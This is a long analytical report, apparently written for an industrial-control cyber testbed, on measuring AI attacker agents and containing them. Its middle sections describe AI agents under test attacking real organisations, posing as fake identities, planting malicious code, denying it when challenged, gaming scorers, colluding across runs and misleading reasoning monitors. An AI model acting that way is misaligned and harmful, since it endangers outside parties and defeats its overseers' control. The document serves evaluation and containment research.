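The jump from no successes to all successes exaggerates the difference between the models. When a range has a single goal, a modest gain in skill can take a model from always failing to always succeeding. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the security firm Irregular's account of tests it ran with OpenAI, compares the same two generations on 226 separate challenges that use real systems. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of them (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%). These results still show a big improvement, but they are a better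 guide to its size than the results from Zero Energy.

Very high or very low scores also make it hard to compare defences. If an agent succeeds in every run, a new barrier between two networks could make its work twice as hard without changing the score. Testbed staff should therefore adjust each scenario until the agent succeeds in perhaps a third to two-thirds of its runs, and then add the defence they want to study.

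### How much ten attempts can show

Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. If an agent succeeds in three of ten runs on a range, the true rates consistent with this result, called the 95% confidence interval, extend from about 7% to 65%. At a true rate of 65%, ten runs would produce three or fewer successes only about one time in 40, and at 7% they would produce three or more about equally rarely. The agent could therefore be one that nearly always fails or one that usually succeeds.

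Scores can shift by a run or so. According to The Decoder, AISI first reported that GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in two of ten runs; AISI later reported three. The completion rate rose by half, but the two results are statistically almost indistinguishable.

More runs narrow the interval, but only slowly. To halve its width, a testbed needs about four times as many.

| Result | True success rates that fit | Cost at $85 a run | Cost at $5,000 to $10,000 a run |
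|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% | $850 | $50,000 to $100,000 |
| 9 of 30 | 15% to 49% | $2,550 | $150,000 to $300,000 |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% | $8,500 | $500,000 to $1 million |

The higher price is the Bank for International Settlements bulletin's figure for an attack with Mythos, so whether a testbed can afford a hundred runs will depend mainly on the model. Time also limits the number of runs. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median of 15.4 hours per run, a hundred runs would take one virtual copy 64 days, or ten copies less than a week. A physical plant that managed one run a day would need 100 of its 250 working days a year.

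Comparing models or defences also takes many runs. The newer Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones in six of ten runs and the older version in three, but a gap that large could be chance. If both versions had a true success rate of 45%, two sets of ten runs would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real change from 30% to 60%, a testbed would need about 42 runs of each version, and for a change from 30% to 40% it would need about 360 of each. AISI also had the new success on Cooling Tower, which is further evidence of a real improvement.

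Tests on the example range will often involve the smaller kind of change. Suppose the nine utilities with the common controller want to know whether a stricter password rule helps, and the rule actually cuts the agent's success rate from 40% to 30%. Ten runs with the rule and ten without would probably be too few to detect the effect, and the utilities might then drop a useful protection.

Even a perfect score leaves uncertainty, since twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. Constantin also notes that GPT-6 Astra's 11 successes came from the 11 runs that finished. It is fair to leave out a run that crashed for technical reasons, but the testbed should count a run as a failure if it ended because the agent broke something. One such failure would lower the score from 11 out of 11 to 11 out of 12, or 92%. Before testing starts, the staff should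 write down the number of runs and the rule for excluding any, because it is tempting to stop early when the results look good.

An attacker with a low success rate can still threaten a plant if it can keep trying. At a 30% success rate, it has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, and a 97% chance in ten. This assumes that failures are due to chance. If an agent fails because it lacks a skill needed for this network, further attempts will not help. Each failed attempt on a defended network may also alert someone, a risk that is absent on a range where nobody is watching.

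Repeating one scenario also doesn't measure the risk in others. After a hundred runs against one utility's settings, the host would know that utility's risk fairly well but would still be guessing about the other eleven. AISI treats its range results as weaker evidence than its narrow-task results because it has so few ranges. For a first look at the example range, ten runs on each of the twelve copies would be more useful than 120 on one. The host could then do further runs on the copies where the result was close or the consequences were worst.

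### From the range to a real plant

Several features of these tests make the attacker look stronger than it would be in practice. On the older ranges, nobody tried to stop the agent, and AISI did not penalize it for actions that would set off alarms, so it could try many approaches without having to avoid detection.

Zero Energy corrected some of this, but Zorz lists many remaining gaps. Automated protection was running, but no person or AI system responded to its alerts. One Windows security feature was off because it worked poorly on the virtual machines, and the computers lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small and had no real users. A configuration mistake also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, which gave them a better start than AISI had intended.

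Other features make the attacker look weaker. AISI's harness for the narrow tasks was deliberately simple, and the institute says that better software around the model, bigger budgets or a person steering the agent could all improve the Zero Energy results. Real criminals can help their agents when they get stuck. But AISI disabled the models' safeguards, and an attacker using the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra would have to get past its filters.

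How much these differences matter depends on the operator. A large bank has people watching its network day and night, so a result from an undefended range will overstate the bank's risk. A town with one treatment plant and two staff may have no monitoring, and its network may be smaller than The Last Ones. The undefended range could be a fairly realistic test there.

The larger gap is that Cooling Tower simulates its industrial process, so an agent that finishes it has not shown that it could damage a real pump or that the operators would fail to notice. Two industry tests from October 2026 add some evidence on this, one about the start of an attack and the other about the end.

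The Frenos study measured only planning, but it ran nearly 17,000 tests, of which 2,520 were attempts to construct a complete attack plan, as Sabin reports. If the researchers divided these attempts evenly, each of the ten models had about 250, and chance would move a model's score by no more than about six points either way. That is too little to explain the gap between the best three models and the three frontier models that did far worse. The strongest foreign open-weight model scored 36.2%, also beating those three frontier models, while the best American open-weight model scored only 5.2%.

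The study is good evidence that models differ greatly at planning industrial attacks, but it cannot show how often any of them would succeed in one, because a plan can look complete and still fail at the first machine that behaves unexpectedly. The study also doesn't name the models, so a utility cannot check whether a particular one has improved.

Booz Allen, an American consultancy, had its agents carry out attacks in an isolated OT laboratory. In *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes*, Townsend (2026) reports that AI models met every objective in eight scenarios, adapted when blocked and moved physical equipment. One attack went from the edge of the network to the industrial control network in just over 16 minutes. Booz Allen sells security services, so it benefits from alarming results, and eight scenarios in one laboratory are a small sample. Still,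 the test avoids an objection to AISI's ranges, because the agents moved real machinery.

### Adding defenders and alarms

AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response. Zero Energy has software that detects and blocks attacks, but nobody to act on its warnings. An active defender should lower an agent's success rate, but the AISI scores above do not measure this effect. A shared testbed is best placed to measure it because its members already have defenders, alarms and response times to copy.

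The host could begin by measuring only alarms. It would install the monitoring tools that members use, let the agent run to the end and record the time of every alarm. The staff could then work out what different response times would have achieved.

Suppose the agent attacks a copy of one utility 40 times and reaches the pump controls in 24 runs (60%). In 14 of those, the first alarm sounds at least two hours before the agent reaches the pumps. A utility that can isolate its control network within two hours of an alarm would have stopped those 14, leaving ten successes in 40 (25%). Another utility checks its alarms every morning and may need up to 12 hours. If only two of the runs gave that much warning, 22 would still have succeeded (55%). Each member can therefore use the same 40 runs to estimate the agent's success rate given its own staffing, and how much an on-call rota would lower it.

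These calculations leave out false alarms and the agent's reaction to a response. The host should also run the monitoring tools for a few weeks without any attack and count the false alarms, because an operator will soon stop looking if a tool raises thirty false alarms a day. The agent would behave differently if somebody responded, perhaps by working more slowly or trying another route, so the host should repeat some runs with somebody responding.

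In that second set, an alarm would trigger the utility's planned response, such as disconnecting a computer or closing the link to the control network, after the utility's usual delay. The agent's instructions would state that detection can end the run. If its success rate then falls sharply, the earlier successes probably depended on actions that were easy to detect. If it barely falls, the utility's alarms are sounding too late or the planned response does not block the agent's route.

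An AI defender could respond faster than a person. If the host uses one, it should keep the same version of the defender while it compares attackers, and the same attacker while it compares defenders. People should defend in only a small share of the runs because they get tired and learn the scenario. A blue team that has seen an attack five times may no longer respond as a team new to the attack would.

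### A "no damage" condition

Most ranges measure only whether the agent reached its goal. In a plant, it also matters whether the agent disturbed the process. One agent might freeze a controller while exploring and cut off a town's water without reaching the pumps. Another might gain control of the pumps without disturbing anything, which would suit an attacker who wants to wait. The five US agencies judged that the attackers studying Siemens controllers in August 2026 were preparing in this way.

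A "no damage" condition makes the difference measurable. Before the runs, plant engineers set safe limits for values such as tank level, water pressure and disinfectant dose. Sensors on a separate network that the agent cannot reach record these values throughout, because an intruder who controls a PLC may also control what operators see on their screens. If any value leaves its limits, the run counts as damaging, whatever the agent achieved.

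In one series on the example range, 30 invented runs might end like this:

| | Process stayed within limits | Process left its limits |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reached the pump controls | 9 runs | 3 runs |
| Agent did not reach them | 12 runs | 6 runs |

If the utility counted only full completions, it would see 12 bad runs in 30, or 40%. But the six runs in which the agent failed and still upset the plant would also have harmed customers, bringing the total to 18, or 60%. The utility needs better detection to address the nine quiet successes. It also needs equipment that tolerates unexpected traffic and staff who can switch to manual operation to limit the harm from the nine damaging runs.

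An operator considering an AI agent as an authorised attacker on a live system could first apply the same condition, requiring the agent to reach its goal on a replica without once leaving the safe limits. Small samples are a more serious problem here. Thirty harmless runs in a row would still be compatible with a damage rate of up to about 12%, which no water company should accept. Lowering that upper bound to 1% would take about 370 harmless runs in a row, and the result would hold only for that model, harness and plant.

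The host could do 370 runs on a virtual copy but would have to repeat at least some of them on real controllers. Until someone does this, an operator has no good statistical basis for running an agent on a live plant, however well the agent scores as an attacker.

The record of each run should also show whether the agent stayed within its scope. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that the institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after agents went beyond their task and acted against real people. A run that reaches the goal by going outside its scope should not count as a success.

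## Whether AI attackers stay within the rules

Members of the example range also need to know whether an AI agent will attack only the systems it is supposed to attack. An unsanctioned action is anything the agent does outside the scope of its test. In 2026, agents under test took unsanctioned actions against real companies and people. Schneier (2026) calls this "genie behavior" in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*.

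Most of the record comes from AISI, OpenAI and Anthropic, which ran the models. They have the transcripts and have published embarrassing details, but each also decided what to investigate. Outside evidence makes a publicity stunt unlikely, though some commentators suspected one to show off the developers' new tools, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. GitHub, the site where programmers share code, confirmed that some of the agents' actions broke its terms of service. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, had contacted the FBI before OpenAI realised that its own models had broken in, The Decoder reports.

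### AISI's ranges, 25 to 28 July

AISI compared a new cyber range with an existing one by running seven models on the two, for a total of 122 runs. According to OpenAI (2026), the agents had to break into three connected simulated environments and retrieve a hidden piece of data, the flag. AISI had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and given the agents internet access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that the two sides had not fully agreed on how these internet-connected tests would run.

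AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Willison (2026), who quotes AISI's technical report, describes how a Mythos 5 agent searched the internet for words related to its task, found a public open-source project and apparently mistook it for part of the exercise. The agent proposed a change to the project that contained malicious code. It looked up the project's maintainers, wrote to them under invented identities and used a second account to vouch for the change. When another user publicly warned that the change was malware, the agent denied it. It then replaced the malicious code with a new variant and claimed to have corrected an accident, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in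 UK cyber test*.

Other runs continued from where earlier ones had stopped. One agent posted public messages offering to work with any other agent on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions came from one run, in which it used an access token that another developer's agent had left in public. It also registered accounts with outside services and put a server holding attack code on the public internet. OpenAI found no evidence that any real system contacted the server.

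On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of the testing systems. The evaluation had no monitor of its own. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. By then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

AISI found no resulting real-world harm. A human maintainer rejected the malicious change, and a member of the public who distrusted the code opened it only in an isolated environment, which the agent briefly accessed. No agent tried to break out of AISI's own sandbox, the sealed set of virtual machines it ran on. But AISI admits that several cases came close to causing harm, and that avoiding it depended on people being vigilant.

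AISI reports the number of runs for both models involved, so readers can calculate a rate for each. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one run, so the other nine runs were Mythos 5's.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Rate | True rates that fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 10% to 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | Under 1% to 15% |
| The other five models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | Up to 8% |

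These rates are a poor guide to what the models would do elsewhere. The last column assumes that the runs were independent, but most of the 19 actions belonged to one sustained effort by one agent, and later agents reused what earlier ones had left behind. GPT-5.6 Sol might have stayed within the rules if it had never found the other agent's token.

AISI had also made a mistake in the instructions for some runs, which led the agent to conclude that it could not solve the task without going outside its scope. If Mythos 5 got more of these runs than the other models, its rate looks worse than it should. Correcting the instructions would not have reduced the rate to zero, because in some runs the agent went outside its scope even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

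AISI arranged for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to review the incident independently. When AISI published its account in August, the two were still settling what the review would cover.

### OpenAI's models and Hugging Face

The largest incident of the year began while OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to obtain a flag. Each agent worked alone in a sandbox with no internet access, but it could install software through a shared internal service. OpenAI had left out the classifiers, standing instructions and reviewing systems that protect its public products, and its monitors for reading models' reasoning were not running.

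OpenAI had several early warnings. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that agents in training began leaving each other messages on the software service in May. An internal team noticed this in late May, along with some forbidden internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June and responders traced it to an ExploitGym run, but the staff on call advised that the run didn't need to be stopped. The agents' activity crashed the service on 4 July. OpenAI removed the agents' access, blocked the routes it knew about and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had a new message board and a new route to the internet.

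Two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what happened next. In their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), they estimate that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, sent more than 70,000 messages and files over the board. About 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

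Between 11 and 13 July the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers. They obtained passwords and other credentials, copied four private code repositories and saw a limited amount of internal data. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis, according to The Decoder, and agents also compromised credentials on four other platforms. Other agents then gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

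Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring did not raise an alert until 19 July, and the company connected the alert to the break-in the next day. Nobody at OpenAI stopped the attack while it was happening. Wijk and colleagues found that it weakened on 12 July because it had found little that the agents could use and because many of the runs had ended, including those of every agent they identified as a central coordinator.

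According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents searched Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool the scoring program. Many had impossible tasks and worked out, within hours, how to produce the flags without solving them. But they had read the published paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the program would also check how they had obtained each flag. OpenAI's version did not include this check, so the agents could have submitted the flags they already had.

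Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong. One wrote that it was "arguably unauthorized" and carried on. Another paused because its instructions did not cover real outside systems, but took a fellow agent's go-ahead, posted with a six-minute deadline, as permission. A few refused to take part. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during one phase of the attack joined in.

The outside investigation mostly covered 7 to 13 July, so it left out the missed warnings in May and June. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published version. The investigators took no payment and noted in the text where they thought an important passage had been cut. Their account is the best independent evidence about any of the year's incidents.

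### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reviews 141,006 runs in which Claude might have reached the internet and reports three incidents across six runs. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, the company found a fourth incident because its first search had missed some transcripts. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

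All four incidents happened during exercises built by the security firm Irregular. In each, Anthropic told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access and asked it to capture a flag from a fictional target, but did not tell it which systems were in scope. A misconfiguration had left the internet accessible.

| Model | How it left the exercise | Who was affected | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
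| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Accidentally cut off its own target, then tried to give up and could not | An outside party, whose system it controlled as an administrator | The token budget ran out |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Mistook a real company for a fictional one with almost the same name | The company, which lost user data and at least one account | The company's system stopped responding |
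| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package on a public software registry | 15 systems that installed it, and a security firm whose database it entered | The registry removed the package within an hour, and the session later timed out |
| Internal research model | Lost its target to an automatic shutdown and went looking for it | One outside organisation | The agent recognised a real company and stopped |

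None of the victims that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had noticed anything. The Opus 4.6 case took place in January and was discovered seven months later. Luck limited the damage from the malicious package. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to check them for malware. If an ordinary company had installed it, the agent would have been inside that company's systems.

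A similar case involved an OpenAI model during Irregular's exercises. Again, a fictional target shared its name with a real website, and the model had internet access by mistake. The model exploited a basic weakness in the site and used credentials it found there. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular admitted the mistake but maintained that models need internet access for a full test of their abilities.

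In July, Anthropic also put most of the blame on the set-up, calling the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, meaning a failure to match the model's goals to its developers'. Anthropic (2026) withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too heavily on Claude's stated beliefs. After further tests, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that suited their task.

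### Why the agents broke the rules

There are four main explanations. The agents may have been stuck on tasks they could not solve, they may have mistaken the real world for part of a fictional scenario, they may not have been told clearly enough what was off limits, or their training may have left them too willing to break rules. The cause matters because a host can fix a broken task or an unclear instruction, but can only respond to a problem with a model's training by choosing a different model or containing it better.

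Anthropic's September study is the most useful for telling the explanations apart. It restarted a model partway through the record of an incident, changed something the model could see, and counted how often the model still did the same thing.

If the trouble comes from agents persisting on tasks nobody can solve, it should be concentrated on those tasks and fade when agents have a way to give up. The OpenAI figures fit this well. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. At Anthropic, the early Opus 4.6 tried eight times to abandon its task. The researchers gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken exercise without penalty, and it always used the command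 within four turns of losing its target. When they restarted it later in the run, after it had begun to debate whether the internet was real, it gave up within ten turns in only 40% of cases.

Persistence does not explain every case, though. AISI's agents sometimes went out of scope on solvable tasks. Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions at Anthropic. It had reached the real internet by about the 30th and decided to publish the malicious package by about the 70th, when it was still far from exhausting the alternatives.

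The second explanation, that the agent believes the scenario is fictional, predicts that it will stop once it sees that its target is real, and some agents did. When the researchers added a statement to the internal research model's reasoning that its surroundings were real, the model backed off in every run, compared with 5.5% of runs without the statement.

Opus 4.7 did not fit this pattern. When asked at various points during its attack, it identified its target as a real operating company 89% of the time, but it usually assumed the company had agreed to take part. The agents that attacked Hugging Face also knew it was a real outside service.

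Mythos 5 is the hardest case. It wrote early on that publishing its package on the real internet would be "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution", but then reasoned its way to the conclusion that the internet was simulated. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence from the run on its own, judged that 79% of it came from real systems. During the run, Mythos 5 clearly read the evidence that way in about 1% of its actions. Adding stronger signs that the target was real, at the point where it chose its plan, raised the share of runs in which it acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%. It still went ahead just as often, in about 45% of runs. It abandoned its original plan only when a line in the output stated outright that the host was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing in 22% of runs.

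The belief seems to have been partly an excuse. Mythos 5 admitted possible harm 27% of the time when the researchers told it its operators would not read the answer, and 13% of the time otherwise. The AISI incident was similar. iTnews reports that the agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real" but still treated the developers there as part of the scenario. AISI considers the evidence on what its agents understood mixed.

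Missing instructions explain much of Opus 4.7's behavior, while evidence that the company was real made little difference. The model continued to interact with the company in about 69% of restarted runs, and in 67% after the researchers added proof that the business was years old. A notice on the company's system that access was forbidden reduced this to 23%, and most of the remaining interaction was reading pages without changing anything. A note from the operator reduced it to zero.

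However, instructions become less effective as a run continues. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of runs when a reminder to touch only the systems named in the task was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% when the reminder came three turns earlier. An agent on a range may work for thousands of turns after reading its scope. According to OpenAI, AISI's instructions did name the networks in scope and several systems that were out of scope, but did not cover what the agent might do on the open internet. Clear scope would probably have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but would have been a weak safeguard against Mythos 5.

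If training is to blame, models should behave differently in the same situation, and they do. Chance alone would give Mythos 5 nine or more of AISI's ten bad runs only about once in 3,000 times, although that figure again treats the runs as independent. Anthropic then built two simulations of the incidents to compare its models. In one, the agent could solve the task only by going outside the stated scope, and in the other, only by testing or breaking its sandbox.

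| Model | Severely harmful act when the only solution was out of scope | Attempt to cross the sandbox boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

A severely harmful act here meant faking an identity, planting malicious code, deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. The absolute rates are probably too high, because the program that ran the scenarios was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The differences between models are more informative, but the ranking depends on the test. Sonnet 4.6 was worst at staying in its sandbox but did far less harm than Mythos 5 in the other test.

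Anthropic can partly explain the self-serving reasoning in Mythos 5. It trained two versions of the model, only one of which had exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when it met a legitimate obstacle. Anthropic released the version without the exercises because employees found it much more usable. It now considers leaving them out a mistake, since a version trained with more of them showed much less self-serving reasoning. OpenAI found a similar fault in one of the training runs behind its internal model. The run rewarded agents for cheating by probing their surroundings, and they did so increasingly.

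The explanations work best together. In most of the incidents, a broken or hopeless task gave the agent a reason to look elsewhere, and open internet access and vague limits gave it the opportunity. Whether it did so depended heavily on the model. The agent's belief that the situation was fictional is the weakest explanation on its own, because the Hugging Face agents and Opus 4.7 behaved similarly without it.

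A testbed would deliberately reproduce several of these conditions, with tasks that agents often fail, classifiers switched off, and instructions to attack something that looks like a real utility. If the copy of a plant in the example range keeps the utility's real name, an agent with a way out of the range could make the same mistake as Opus 4.7.

### What a clean record can prove

A utility might reasonably ask the host to use only agents that have never gone out of scope, but an agent can easily have a short clean record by luck. If Mythos 5 truly goes out of scope in 21% of runs under AISI's conditions, ten runs will all be clean about one time in ten.

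After a long series of clean runs, the highest rate of rule-breaking that still fits the result is about three divided by the number of runs. If the true rate were 3%, a hundred runs would all be clean about one time in 20, so a hundred clean runs cannot rule out a 3% rate. Showing that the rate is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs. The table uses the median cost and time of a GPT-6.2 Astra run on AISI's Zero Energy range.

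| Clean runs in a row | Highest rate that still fits | Cost | Time on one virtual copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | $1,680 | 6 days |
| 100 | 3% | $16,800 | 9 weeks |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | $168,000 | 21 months |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | $5 million | 53 years |

The earlier figures for runs that left a plant undamaged used a stricter standard, allowing only a one-in-40 chance of a clean record by luck. By that standard, the true rate could still be as high as 3.6% after a hundred clean runs, and the last row would need about 37,000 runs.

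A hundred virtual copies working at once could finish 30,000 runs in a little over six months, but developers may well have released a newer model by then. In the example range, ten runs on each of the twelve copies make 120 runs. If an agent goes out of scope in 1% of runs, the chance of this happening at least once in those 120 is 70%. If it does so in one run in 10,000, the chance is about 1%. After 100 clean runs, the host still cannot tell which of these two rates applies.

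The test runs also have to resemble the ones the agent will do later. Anthropic's first review found six bad runs in 141,006, or one in 23,500, while AISI's rate was one in 12 and Mythos 5's rate in the simulated scenario was 82%. In most of Anthropic's runs, leaving the exercise probably wouldn't have helped the model. Relying on one kind of test can be misleading. Mythos 5.1 had a perfect record in the sandbox scenario but committed a severely harmful act in a third of the runs where the solution was out of scope.

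The host would learn more from a few hundred runs designed to tempt the agent than from thousands of easy ones. It could give the agent an impossible task inside a sealed network, with a fake outside company within reach, and see whether it attacks the company. Anthropic now runs a test of this kind before releasing a model. A failure would be hard to interpret, though, because the agent might have recognized that the company was fake. In Anthropic's simulations, the models that did severe harm always correctly described at least part of their surroundings as fake. A few such failures would not prove that the agent would attack a real company, but they would be a good reason not to rely on its restraint.

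A record of no violations is also only as reliable as the checks behind it. Anthropic's first review, for example, missed the Opus 4.6 incident. If the host's checks catch only half of all unsanctioned actions, a hundred runs with none found are compatible with a true rate of about 6%, twice the figure in the table.

A clean record applies only to the exact model and harness tested. OpenAI estimates that its models' tendency to break into surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym can fall more than a hundredfold when they run with the standing instructions and harness of its public product. A testbed that removes those protections to see the model's full ability cannot rely on a record earned with them in place.

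## Containing the AI attacker

No practical number of clean runs can prove that an agent will stay within its scope, so the host needs a range that can hold an agent trying to leave. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary US guidance for organisations that train or test advanced agents, advises them to expect agents to frequently find and exploit misconfigurations. Anthropic admits in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its cyber tests had relied largely on one layer of protection, the configuration of the test environment.

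### Before a run

The host first separates the range from every operator's network and from its own offices. Physical separation means no cable or radio link joins them. Logical separation uses software rules to keep traffic apart on shared equipment, which is cheaper but easier to get wrong. *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes how AISI set frontier models to attack a staging copy of its own research platform. For under £150 of computation, one model found a five-step route by which an ordinary user could reach other users' work and data. AISI's engineers thought routine review would probably have missed the route, which they have since closed.

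On the example range, a similar flaw would let an agent attacking one utility's copy read the settings of the other eleven. The range should therefore have no physical connection to any utility, and each set of machines should hold only one utility's settings at a time. If a test message sent from one copy arrives in another, the separation has failed.

*Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends two boundaries, one inside the other. The agent, its tools and its targets sit inside the inner boundary. The monitors, network controls and logs sit between the two, out of the agent's reach, and the outer boundary has to hold even if the inner one fails. Staff can also put an imitation company between the boundaries as a decoy. Traffic arriving at the decoy shows the inner boundary has failed.

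Next, the host replaces the internet with local mirrors, which are copies of public software libraries, controller manuals and other reference material. These mirrors are part of the boundary that contains the agent. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI's agents escaped through a vulnerable package proxy, the service that fetched software for them. A safer mirror holds only files that staff copied in beforehand, has no outside connection and accepts no uploads. If an agent downloads a file that staff never put there, the mirror is either fetching from outside or passing files between agents.

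Some traffic may still have to leave the test environment, usually to reach the model. The three US agencies recommend a strict list of permitted destinations where possible, and a monitored gateway for traffic that has to leave. Anthropic asks its testing partners to allow only the connection to the model by default. Each exception should have a written reason and an expiry date. A blocked attempt in the gateway's log shows that the control is working, but traffic that appears in an outside record and not in that log has left by another route.

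Staff then remove anything from the copy that would work in the real world. A password that came with a utility's settings may still give access to the real plant, so staff replace it with a fake one. They also replace names and addresses, since Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose name matched its fictional target's. The safest replacements are the names and address ranges that internet standards reserve and no organisation can own, although an agent may recognise them as artificial. The host could instead register realistic names itself, so that it receives any stray traffic. This step has failed if anyone tries a fake password outside the range, or if one of the utility's original addresses is still in a controller's program.

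Someone has to test the containment before every run, and that person should not be its builder. Anthropic's incidents began with a misunderstanding between the company and its testing partner about whether the machines could reach the internet. Lu suggests that an independent verifier examine a separately collected record of network traffic to see whether a control actually blocked a test connection.

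The model itself then tests the sandbox. Anthropic asks partners to have it look for weaknesses in the sandbox's configuration and then try to escape, with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The test runs under close human supervision with no internet access, ideally inside a second sandbox. The US agencies accept AI systems as testers of controls only where an out-of-scope action could not harm critical systems, so the host should run this test before loading any utility's settings. The exercise is good at finding holes but cannot certify that there are none, since even fifty failed escapes would be compatible with a success rate of about 6% per attempt.

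Agents are more likely to break the rules when a task is broken, so Anthropic wants testers to confirm that every challenge is solvable in principle, and AISI has promised similar checks. Testers can confirm this on ranges where the designers planted a solution, but a copy of a real utility may have no way in, which is what the utility hopes for. The host can still check that the target is switched on and that the starting password works. It should also give the agent a command for reporting that it is stuck, and count the report as a valid result. If several agents fail at the same early step, the set-up is probably at fault.

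Finally, the host writes the scope into the agent's instructions. Anthropic advises phrasing limits as orders, such as "You should not access the internet", because its own prompts had wrongly told models that they had no internet access. AISI had not told its agents to avoid deceiving people because earlier models had not clearly needed that instruction. Instructions on the example range should forbid contacting anyone outside, opening accounts and interfering with other runs. The harness should repeat them before risky steps because the effect of reminders fades.

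The Australian Signals Directorate's *Securing AI testing environments* (2026) cautions against relying solely on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The harness should therefore withhold any tool the task does not need. The monitor checks actions against the written scope, so if it often cannot classify an action as allowed or forbidden, the scope is worded too vaguely.

### During a run

A live monitor has to act before the agent's action takes effect. Anthropic has built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before the harness carries it out, ends the task and alerts a person.

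A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning can be misled by it. When Anthropic tested its monitors on its own incidents, the live blocking monitors caught the behaviour reliably. The monitors that review the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's argument that everything was simulated also misled them. The live monitors' success is weaker evidence than it seems, since Anthropic built them after the incidents and knew what to look for.

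At least one monitor should therefore see only actions and network traffic. Simple rules also help because, as Lu points out, a control can block access to the public internet without analyzing the agent's plans.

The US guidance also warns against relying only on AI monitors, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that developers had come to rely almost entirely on these monitors because there was so much data to read. A testbed has far fewer runs than a developer, so its staff can read everything the monitors flag and a random sample of the rest.

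Some events should stop a run without waiting for anyone's judgement:

| Event | Automatic response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Unlisted traffic reaches the outer boundary | End the run and close the gateway | The next step could affect a real system |
| A monitor or log stops working | Pause the run | Nobody can tell what the agent is doing |
| The agent obtains a password for the host's own systems | End the run and cancel the password | It could switch off the controls |
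| The agent finds a message from another run | End both runs | Cooperating agents share ways out, and their results are no longer independent |
| A reading on a physical plant passes its safety limit | Bring the plant to a safe state and end the run | People or equipment could be hurt |
| The run reaches its time or token limit | End the run normally | The test is over |

Lu would let a run continue after an agent crosses the inner boundary, as long as staff can still watch it and the outer boundary is safe, because the agent's next moves are informative. Anthropic wants testers to end the exercise when a run violates its scope. Anthropic's rule is the better default for a shared testbed, because a utility learns nothing about its own defences from watching an agent explore the host's decoys. Lu's rule suits runs designed to study escape. In either case, Lu advises keeping the monitor's findings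 from the agent, which might otherwise learn what the evaluators are looking for.

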